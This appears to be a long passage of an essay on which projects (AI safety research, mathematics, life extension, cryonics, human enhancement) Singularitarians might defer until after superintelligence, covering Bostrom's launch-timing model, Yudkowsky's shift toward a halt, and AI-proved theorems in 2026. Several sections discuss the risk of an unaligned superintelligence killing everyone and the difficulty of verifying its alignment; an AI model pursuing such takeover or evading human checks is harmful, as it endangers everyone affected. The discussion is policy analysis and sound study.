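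Ord advised building up people, money and influence over the following decade and leaving most specialised research until later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, more than 25 years away. He called that a long time, and one reader asked whether it was.

The reader had a good reason. Suppose AI might arrive in either 10 years or 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. If AI arrives in year 10, research done now will be nearly all the research there is, so it will count for far more than if AI arrives in year 50. Another reader replied that early researchers take the easy discoveries and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the effects cancel out. That is true only if the later researchers get to do their work before AI arrives.

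Someone else objected that a movement needs real research to attract good researchers, and that talking about research mostly attracts people who like to talk. Ord had allowed for some of this by accepting early research that helped with recruitment or showed which risks were credible. When the essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum twelve years later, readers were still debating whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research.

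### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics has provided the best test so far of the idea that some work is better left until later. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its AI systems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that day as one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

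Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI had invented a completely new kind of code, which she called "some alien craziness", and that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

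In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The original hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had "provisionally put aside" the search for a proof after a few attempts, because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. His reason for deferring the proof, which took another 167 years, was much the same as Bostrom's.

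Three days after that post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, that the complexity classes VP and VNP are different. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives both bounds, of which Anthropic's is slightly stronger. If either company had not released its proof, the other's would have provided the basic answer within a few hours. This is another case of Haggstrom's puzzle about simultaneous discoveries, except that AI made both discoveries.

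These results strongly support the premise that machines will eventually do some of this work faster than people can. A complexity theorist who had given up on the Unique Games Conjecture in 2014 to work on AI safety would have had twelve years for a more urgent problem, and the proof would still have arrived in 2026 if the AI did not need anything she would have discovered.

That condition is hard to check. Moshkovitz complained that the paper mentioned a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applied, so human research contributed something, but nobody yet knows how much.

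A result from late October shows the dependence much more clearly. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and all finite groups are built from basic pieces called finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list of these pieces was complete, in more than 500 articles spanning roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the whole proof in Lean, which took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

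The agents exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and the project also led to a new result in group theory. For one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, they took a different route because a published argument had a flaw. But they started from a plan that followed the original human proof, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books behind the project in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If the original mathematicians had waited for better tools, the agents would have had no proof to translate. An AI might have found its own, but we can't tell from this project how long that would have taken.

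Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published nine days later, describes a similar project. The company converted into Lean a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages, which Johan de Jong started in 2005 and many others helped write. AI finished both projects quickly because people had not waited to start the work.

AI depended on people in another way when OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The committee of five experts who reviewed the proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. They also found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills.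 The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

A computer can check that a proof is valid, but somebody has to know whether it proves the right thing. If every physicist who understood Yang–Mills theory had left the field to wait for AI, nobody could have written the tests for that. So a field that defers its hardest problems still needs people who understand them. Human mathematicians also remained useful after an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. They substantially improved its result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

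Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes first, so they would probably have lost their chance of credit if they had waited for an AI to prove the theorem. Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), describes "a complicated mix of feelings" about OpenAI's results on a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school.

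Speed can also do harm in mathematics. After OpenAI's October release, some enthusiasts called for AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. The argument from precedent applies here too, because later proofs will build on the definitions in the first big library, and replacing those definitions becomes harder as more work depends on them.

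### What mathematics cannot tell us about other projects

None of these results needed a Singularity. The models proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, yet they were not superintelligent in the sense used here, which means exceeding people in nearly all areas. Someone who had planned to leave mathematics until after the Singularity would have waited longer than necessary. The decision to wait should depend on when AI becomes good enough at the particular job, which may differ by many years between jobs.

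Mathematics was always likely to be among the first projects that machines took on. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so people can use the proof without trusting the machine that found it. Good's condition that the machine be docile therefore matters much less in mathematics. There is no such check for a theory of consciousness or a proposal for dividing up the asteroids, so anyone who accepts one from a superintelligence is relying on its goals as well as its intelligence.

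Some evidence suggests that AI also does worse at such work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the gap may close. For now, the results are a reason for caution about leaving AI safety to AI, because much AI safety research is open-ended.

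Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, but they worry that technology will outpace them. On either view, reforming those institutions is a poor project to postpone. For example, AI may soon find drug candidates much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want people to start working out how to make testing faster and more efficient. A chemist might reasonably leave the search for new molecules to AI, but if regulators also wait, the drugs it finds will reach patients years later than they could have.

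## Should life extension and cryonics wait?

Life extension is the hardest case for the deferral claim, because a treatment for ageing that arrives forty years late does nothing for the people who died in the meantime.

### What the number of deaths per day proves

The early Singularitarians took those deaths into account. Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 a day comes to about 55 million a year, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the present toll at 170,000 a day. Yudkowsky used his figure as a reason to hurry the Singularity rather than to fund medicine. He argued that leaving the Singularity to a later generation would not change humanity's options and would condemn many living people "to certain death by old age".

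Whether to fund a cure for ageing or work towards a Singularity depends on how much sooner the money would bring each about, as well as on how many lives each would save per day. If a Singularity ended all deaths, bringing it forward by one day would save 150,000 lives. Ageing causes roughly two-thirds of deaths worldwide, so bringing a complete cure for it forward by a day would save about 100,000. If a million dollars brought the cure forward by a day and the Singularity by an hour, the cure would be a much better use of the money. If it brought both forward by a day, the Singularity would be better, as long as it went well.

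In 2000 Yudkowsky could reasonably think that a small group would make more difference working on the Singularity than on medicine, since medicine already had many researchers and the Singularity had hardly any. He also still believed that reaching the Singularity quickly gave humanity its best chance of survival. Someone who doubts this can accept his figure and still spend the money on biology.

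Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died in November 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) told friends that he used to say all four of his grandparents would still be alive "when the last star in the Milky Way burns out". His grandparents were all still alive, but he did not expect to say this again. He wrote that even if humanity made it through the Singularity, it would be too late, because one of the people he loved would not be there.

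### Staying alive until better medicine arrives

Kurzweil proposed leaving only the hardest part until later. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman described three "bridges" to a very long life. The first is what doctors already know about diet, exercise and the early detection of disease. Using it should keep people alive until the second, biotechnology that can slow or reverse much of ageing. That should keep them alive until the third, nanotechnology that can repair the body cell by cell.

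How useful this advice is depends on age. A woman who is 60 now will be 79 in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, so exercise and blood-pressure tablets might be enough to keep her alive until then. A man who is 85 now would need a treatment that does not exist yet to live that long. Kurzweil also took large numbers of supplements every day, for which the evidence is much weaker than for exercise. The basic advice is sound even if no Singularity comes, and following it takes nothing away from AI research.

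The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wanted scientists to work on ageing directly. He describes ageing as a build-up of damage, such as cells that have stopped dividing but do not die, and waste that cells cannot break down. In his view, doctors need to repair this damage often enough to keep it below the level that makes people ill, but they don't need to understand everything that causes it.

The repairs also don't have to be perfect. Suppose a treatment makes 60-year-olds biologically 30 again but cannot repair some kinds of damage. They will be biologically 60 for a second time at about 90, and researchers will have had thirty years to develop something better. If medicine keeps adding more than one year of remaining life for every year that passes, death from ageing keeps moving further away. De Grey called this rate of progress "longevity escape velocity" and the moment medicine reaches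 it the "Methuselarity", after the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years.

The Methuselarity resembles the Singularity in name, but it does not require a self-improving machine or even accelerating progress. De Grey thought progress could slow once the first treatments worked, because each round of repair would leave researchers with fewer kinds of damage to tackle and more time to tackle them.

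De Grey needs life expectancy to rise at least four times as fast as it has in the past, and among people who are already old. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy at birth rose by about three months a year for well over a century, and much of the early gain came from saving children.

If he is right, delay does much more harm than it seems to. Someone who dies a year before the first good treatment misses that treatment and every later one it would have kept her alive to receive. A Singularitarian can make the same argument about a Singularity that comes a year late, so the argument makes both causes more urgent without showing which should come first.

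Some advocates of life extension saw no need to choose between it and AI. Fight Aging!'s 2006 blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* said that general AI would have little direct bearing on life extension in the near future. It would matter a great deal in the longer run, because biologists were already struggling to manage their data and AI tools would help. The writer wished the Singularity Institute luck, admired its success in attracting the investor Peter Thiel, and hoped for more organisations like it in the longevity field.

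One reader, Kip, asked why the Institute's members worked so hard to bring about an event they feared. He quoted its website, which still promised to accelerate the Singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". Tyler Emerson, who then ran the Institute, replied on Fight Aging! that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the purpose now was to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and, if so, to create it. By 2006 the Institute's director was no longer offering speed as the goal, although the argument from deaths per day had depended on it.

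### Bostrom's surgery

Twenty years later, Bostrom revived the argument and quantified it. He compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but she will die without it, so she has to decide whether to have it now or wait for a better surgeon.

He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. An average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that went well would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07 per cent in rich countries. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

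(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

About two-thirds of that tolerance for risk comes from defeating ageing. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Waiting may be better than either choice, because safety researchers can use the time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a good launch, 1/1,400. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. If the launch comes in year *t*, the expected number of years left to a person alive today is

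(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The term before the plus sign is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, even the patient policy in this model is to launch when the chance of killing everybody is about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of waiting would cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of the population would die of other causes in that year. The two balance once we subtract the people who would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

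Bostrom then adds discounting, which gives a year of life less weight the further off it is. Discounting makes waiting more attractive, because most of the 1,400 years are far away while the danger of dying in the launch is near.

| Risk if launched now | Risk removed each year | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
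| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years |

In the last row, where safety research is very slow and nobody discounts the future, waiting achieves so little that the best policy is to launch at once, despite a 50 per cent chance of extinction. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best policy is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once. If people value each extra year a little less than the one before, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and these large changes are a good reason to follow his advice.

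Bostrom's practical conclusion, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more detailed version in which safety research speeds up once developers have a working artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for the next year, and slows down after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent and developers could reach AGI sooner, their best plan would be to do so immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, until the fast progress ended.

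The plan depends on developers being willing to pause just after racing each other. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. A developer could not pause alone for 1.3 years without losing that lead, so the pause would require an agreement between developers, which racing makes harder to reach.

### Only the people alive now

Bostrom's model covers only people who already exist, as his subtitle indicates (*Mundane Considerations for Existing People*). He leaves future generations for later work and warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

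This did not satisfy Haggstrom, who had admired Bostrom's earlier work on the danger of human extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, he finds the restriction very uncharacteristic, because that work helped found longtermism, the view that people who may live far in the future matter a great deal. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from certain assumptions.

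Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom calculates people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants developers to have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

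Consent is the stronger of these objections. A heart patient decides for herself and risks only her own life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have not heard of the plan. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint, under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that one can work out what serves people's interests without settling who should decide. That is fair, but the surgery comparison makes it easy to forget that who should decide is still an open question.

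Other readers questioned the restriction itself. One was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, even though nobody loses anything on the view Bostrom was modelling. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on comforts for present citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, and often leave later generations with large debts. Both can be right, because people may care less about future generations than about themselves and still care much more than they do in the model.

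A little concern of that kind makes the best wait much longer. A commenter rebuilt Bostrom's simplest model and assumed people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120. If they would give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

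Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse the restricted view, all things considered. He thinks of it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have votes, and he had written earlier papers from the point of view of future generations. He also denied having called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The figure is only the point at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy, before any other considerations are counted.

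An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatments. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which would justify almost no risk. Bostrom's calculation depends on both a safe superintelligence and a society that shares the medicine.

Even if everyone received it, people would disagree about the launch date. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. He suspects that people who hold it are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. In a study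 of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Cryonics as insurance

If the problem with waiting is that people will die before the Singularity, cryonics could make waiting much less harmful. A preserved person does not age, so it hardly matters to her whether the cure comes in ten years or two hundred. Many members of cryonics organizations pay for preservation with a life insurance policy, and supporters often describe cryonics itself as insurance for people who cannot wait.

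A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that Bostrom's arithmetic supports cryonics. In the paper, *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. If *x* is instead the chance that cryonics fails, then even at 90 per cent a patient gains 140 years on average, assuming revived patients live for 1,400. The procedure begins after legal death, so the patient gives up only money, and it puts nobody else's life at risk.

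Another reader thought that cryonics undermined the case for an early launch. In the last row of the table, the risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year. Launching at once gives each person an expected 700 years. If preservation gave her a 60 per cent chance of revival once the risk was close to zero, she could expect 840 years by waiting. But at that rate the risk would take nearly four centuries to fall to 1 per cent, and some organisation would have to look after her throughout. If research removed 10 per cent a year, the wait would be about 37 years, which is much more plausible.

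Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a later launch. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and have done for decades. He sees the obstacle as social, because hardly anyone signs up and people dislike the thought of leaving their own time and waking among strangers. With so few people signed up, cryonics does almost nothing to reduce the harm that waiting does to the population as a whole.

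Cryonics works only if civilisation survives, somebody learns how to revive people, and whoever controls that ability wants to use it. It can therefore help people who die before a good Singularity, but not if a superintelligence kills everyone. Only revival can wait until after the Singularity. Storage has to exist before the patient dies, and better preservation methods are worth most to people who will die soon.

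### Could slower ageing buy time for safety?

Bostrom concedes that progress in life extension could be a reason to delay superintelligence, which reverses the claim that life extension should wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without help from a superintelligence, Bostrom says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching one. Most people now alive could expect to live that long, and researchers would have had half a century to make the superintelligence safe. The delay would mean five years of deaths at the present rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, equivalent to about nine and a half years at the present rate.

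In his simplest model, a lower death rate makes it worth waiting longer to launch. If a launch today carries a 50 per cent risk and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait at present death rates is 9.4 years, and a person alive now has a 64 per cent chance of both reaching the launch and surviving it. If the death rate fell by 90 per cent immediately, the best wait would be 32 years and that chance would rise to 91 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk today, a treatment that cut the death rate by only a third would lengthen the best wait from 8 months to 4 years.

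The effect is weaker in the detailed model, where safety research progresses fastest soon after AGI exists. If AGI were available now with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years at present death rates. If the death rate fell at once to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 6.3 years with a 3 per cent discount rate, or 14.9 years with 1.5 per cent.

Life extension would also give safety researchers more time. Older people would have less reason to demand a hasty launch of superintelligence, and the argument that each day of delay means more deaths would be much weaker. A Singularitarian who defers life extension to work on safe superintelligence is therefore deferring something that would help that work.

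Yet Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He says that one could push the best date back considerably, but he covers the possibility only with some qualitative remarks and a few tables that assume it has already happened. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that Bostrom therefore treats its probability as almost zero in the main tables, and asked why he would do this when he models the pace of safety research in such detail.

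Bostrom answered without giving a number. He wrote that technical progress on longevity has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would make little difference to death rates worldwide. He saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the work, which he considered another reason to pause late rather than early. He added that longer lives would not be enough on their own, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill people while they waited. If both kinds of danger were under control, he thought, the interests of people alive today would favour much slower and more cautious development of AI.

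In 2025 scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30 per cent. Results in people are much more modest. In a trial published the same year, just over a hundred healthy adults took either low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly reduce fat around the organs, the main outcome, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue.

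Reprogramming is more ambitious. Biologists switch on a few genes that are active in early embryos, hoping to make old cells behave like young ones without losing their identity. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that it had permission from the Food and Drug Administration for the first human trial of the method, in patients with optic nerve damage. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and fairly isolated, but restoring an optic nerve is a long way from rejuvenating a whole body.

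AI has begun to help with this work. In August 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised model had redesigned two of the proteins used in reprogramming. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than fifty times the level of reprogramming markers that the natural ones did. Nobody had yet shown that the new proteins made an animal live longer.

The company Insilico Medicine has taken an AI-designed drug further. It used AI both to choose a target in the body and to design a molecule, rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. It tested the drug on 71 patients for 12 weeks and published the results in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. The company took only about 18 months to find the molecule, but several years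 later it still had to run larger and longer trials.

None of these results suggests that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years, and as of early 2026 no regulator had approved a drug for ageing itself. Cutting the death rate by a third is a closer goal, but it too would require treatments that work in people and reach most of the world. AI may soon supply many more candidates to test, but the people who would benefit most from early results are the least able to wait through the years that trials will still take.

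## Should human enhancement come before or after superintelligence?

Slower ageing might give people more time to make a superintelligence safe, but they would still have to be clever enough to do it. Yudkowsky has taken both sides on whether to raise human intelligence first. In 2000 he wanted AI as soon as possible and thought most enhancement could wait for what the AI would enable. Since about 2023 he has wanted governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and he hopes people with enhanced intelligence will use the time to work out how to build it safely.

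### The race against nanotechnology

In Appendix A of *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky compared technologies by CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time. A CRNS date was his guess at when a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first to speed it up.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to think more rationally | 2015 |
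| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

He treated the invention of nanotechnology as the deadline, because he expected a devastating war soon after it. He thought AI was ten years behind but easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he thought it basically couldn't be ready in time.

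The dates put re-engineered adults five years before AI, so they do not show that AI was closer than every kind of enhancement. In *IA projects*, a message to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999) called intelligence amplification probably "the single easiest Singularity project to run" in strictly technological terms. Surgeons could adapt existing equipment and start from a working brain. He thought a few million dollars would be enough for people willing to "take casualties", but the project was "so illegal that the Supreme Court would burst into flames". AI was the easier choice partly because nobody had banned it, and it would lose that advantage under the laws he now supports.

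Yudkowsky wanted enhanced people mainly as a means to AI. At 19 he offered brain scans, his genes and permission to grow a clone to anyone planning an enhancement project, including Saddam Hussein. The Plan includes enhancement as an emergency measure in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. It proposes attaching tiny devices to someone's neurons in the hope that this person could then write the AI. But Yudkowsky recognized that nanotechnological weapons would probably come first, because devices that work safely inside a brain are harder to build than weapons that work in the open air.

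Some Extropians wanted human enhancement to come first. In July 1999 a member who signed as den Otter wrote that building a superintelligence and hoping for its benevolence was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted to develop uploading instead and then upload everyone involved in the project simultaneously. Paul Hughes (not the sociologist James Hughes) agreed with him in *IA vs. AI* (1999). Hughes complained that the two of them seemed to be in the minority, and said the issue had alienated him from the official transhumanist movement more than anything else.

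Yudkowsky called the proposal "bordering on the absurd". For everyone to upload together in 2060, he argued, somebody would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop him from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter replied that the Singularity was still the most destructive option, and that triggering it to escape other dangers was like using a nuclear weapon against a riot.

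Den Otter also argued that if nanotechnology came in 2015 and was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed, it should make uploading possible soon afterwards, perhaps by 2020. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered with a second timetable that started from the invention of nanotechnology. He expected weapons after three months, shields against accidental outbreaks of self-replicating machines after a year, and uploading after four years, which would be too late. He also rechecked the paper he had cited for the 2040 date. It described only how to map the brain's wiring, and he could not find the estimate he remembered, so the case against uploading depended on a date for which he had no source.

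The deadline that justified the hurry has passed, and nobody has yet built Drexler's assembler, the invention he feared. In the same message he had wondered whether any technology capable of saving the world might be able to blow it up two years before it could save it. He worried about the "abuse" of AI, but thought an AI had one advantage over nanotechnology, since it could have a conscience.

### Emulated people first

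Once Singularitarians began to fear that AI itself would be the disaster, uploading (technically called whole brain emulation) looked more attractive. In the early 2010s, members of LessWrong debated whether to try to develop emulation before AI.

One argument for enhancing humans before building superintelligence compares two scenarios. In the first, scientists build an AI that they believe is Friendly, examine it as well as they can, and connect it to the Internet. In the second, they upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businessmen. If a few of the uploads turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can restrain them, but nobody can restrain the AI if the scientists are wrong about it. The uploads would also start with human motives, and on fast computers they could do years of research in much less time.

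Other members had less faith in human motives, since people with power often misuse it. An upload that kept altering itself might stop resembling the person it came from. If some uploads changed themselves to copy faster or gather more resources, they could eventually replace the others. Uploads who worked faster without being wiser might build a dangerous AI sooner.

One member reported that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute agreed that emulation before AI would probably be better. The most serious objection to hurrying emulation was that the necessary neuroscience might let somebody build a brain-inspired AI first, just as engineers built aeroplanes before machines with flapping wings. The research might also produce crude emulations that were insane or barely human. By then Yudkowsky reportedly preferred accurate emulations of well-chosen people to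 AI, but expected a push towards them to produce something worse first.

One proposal was to speed up only brain scanning, so that good scans would be ready before computers were fast enough to run bad ones. The objection was that better scanners would help careless teams as much as careful ones. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad. The percentages are rhetorical, but most research programmes do end with only some of their problems solved.

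Even a successful emulation project might only postpone the danger. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarised for the reading group in *Superintelligence 27*, points out that people may face a second transition when AI follows. It could be less explosive than going straight to AI, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous, and less different from the AI they had to control. But people would have to survive both transitions. If *e* is the risk from emulation, *a* the later risk from AI, and *d* the risk of going straight to AI, emulation first is safer when

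(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) > 1 − *d*.

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 40 per cent risk and emulation a 15 per cent risk. Developing emulation first is then worthwhile only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 29 per cent. The calculation assumes that the project produces emulations before anyone builds AI.

That now looks very unlikely. In October 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not enough to make even a fly's brain run.

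### Yudkowsky changes sides

In 1999, Yudkowsky thought it reckless to try to slow the Singularity. The following year he advised Singularitarians to oppose any regulation of AI development and to evade it if it passed. By 2016 he wanted more time but saw no way to get it. He told Horgan in a Scientific American interview that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers.

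By 2023 he was asking for such laws anyway. In an interview that year he said alignment would not be solved in a few years, and he hoped people would use the time to enhance human intelligence. He summed up his message on LessWrong as "back off and augment". He made the case again in a January 2025 interview with Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

By then MIRI was also arguing for a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from its governance team, warned of misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as well as loss of control. It recommended that countries build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI, and then agree on a halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the case to the general public.

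They argue for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Scientists can usually recover from such mistakes and try again, but a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would also start with ordinary human feelings, so they would not pose the same alignment problem as an AI.

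Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve alignment. The supplement argues that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. In October 2026, models solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and no catastrophe followed, which weakens the claim about danger. The objection about checking still stands, because a computer can't verify an alignment plan the way it can verify a proof.

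A LessWrong reader asked why someone terrified of machines smarter than people would be comfortable around people with an IQ above 300 and the usual human desire for status. Another answered that people at least care about one another, whereas an AI might say kind things without caring. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people might seize power, so they would enhance only visibly altruistic people, do it slowly, and have them work in a well-designed institution. These precautions are sensible but would make an already slow plan slower.

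Yudkowsky still hopes for the Singularity, but he now wants human enhancement to come first so that enhanced people can build the AI, whereas in 2000 he wanted an AI that could enhance people. His colleague Malo Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could properly steer might bring abundance they could not otherwise achieve. On this view, superintelligence is itself a project to leave until what Bostrom calls "our hopefully more competent successors" can do it better. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the leading AI companies, although in 2000 Yudkowsky opposed suppressing even the technology he feared most.

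The supplement says that AI development has to halt first. Enhancement cannot run alongside it, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI. The supplement also says that people who dislike human enhancement can support the halt and argue about the rest later.

### Would smarter people just build AI sooner?

One worry is that enhanced people might choose to work at AI companies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, takes this worry seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) but thinks smarter people would reduce the danger overall.

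He says he is partly deferring to Yudkowsky, but he also offers a "reversal test" taken from Bostrom. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the safest level. He concludes that raising it would probably help. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone could reject the first premise. Less intelligent researchers would take longer to build a superintelligence, and supporters of a halt want that delay.

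His better argument is that extra intelligence helps careful people more than careless ones. A company that only wants more capable AI can proceed by trial and error until one of its systems is powerful enough to kill everyone. Somebody who wants a safe superintelligence must get it right the first time, and so depends more on understanding the problem in advance. Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter heads of AI companies would see the danger sooner, and that ordinary researchers would find it harder to ignore warnings from people who were obviously smarter and better informed.

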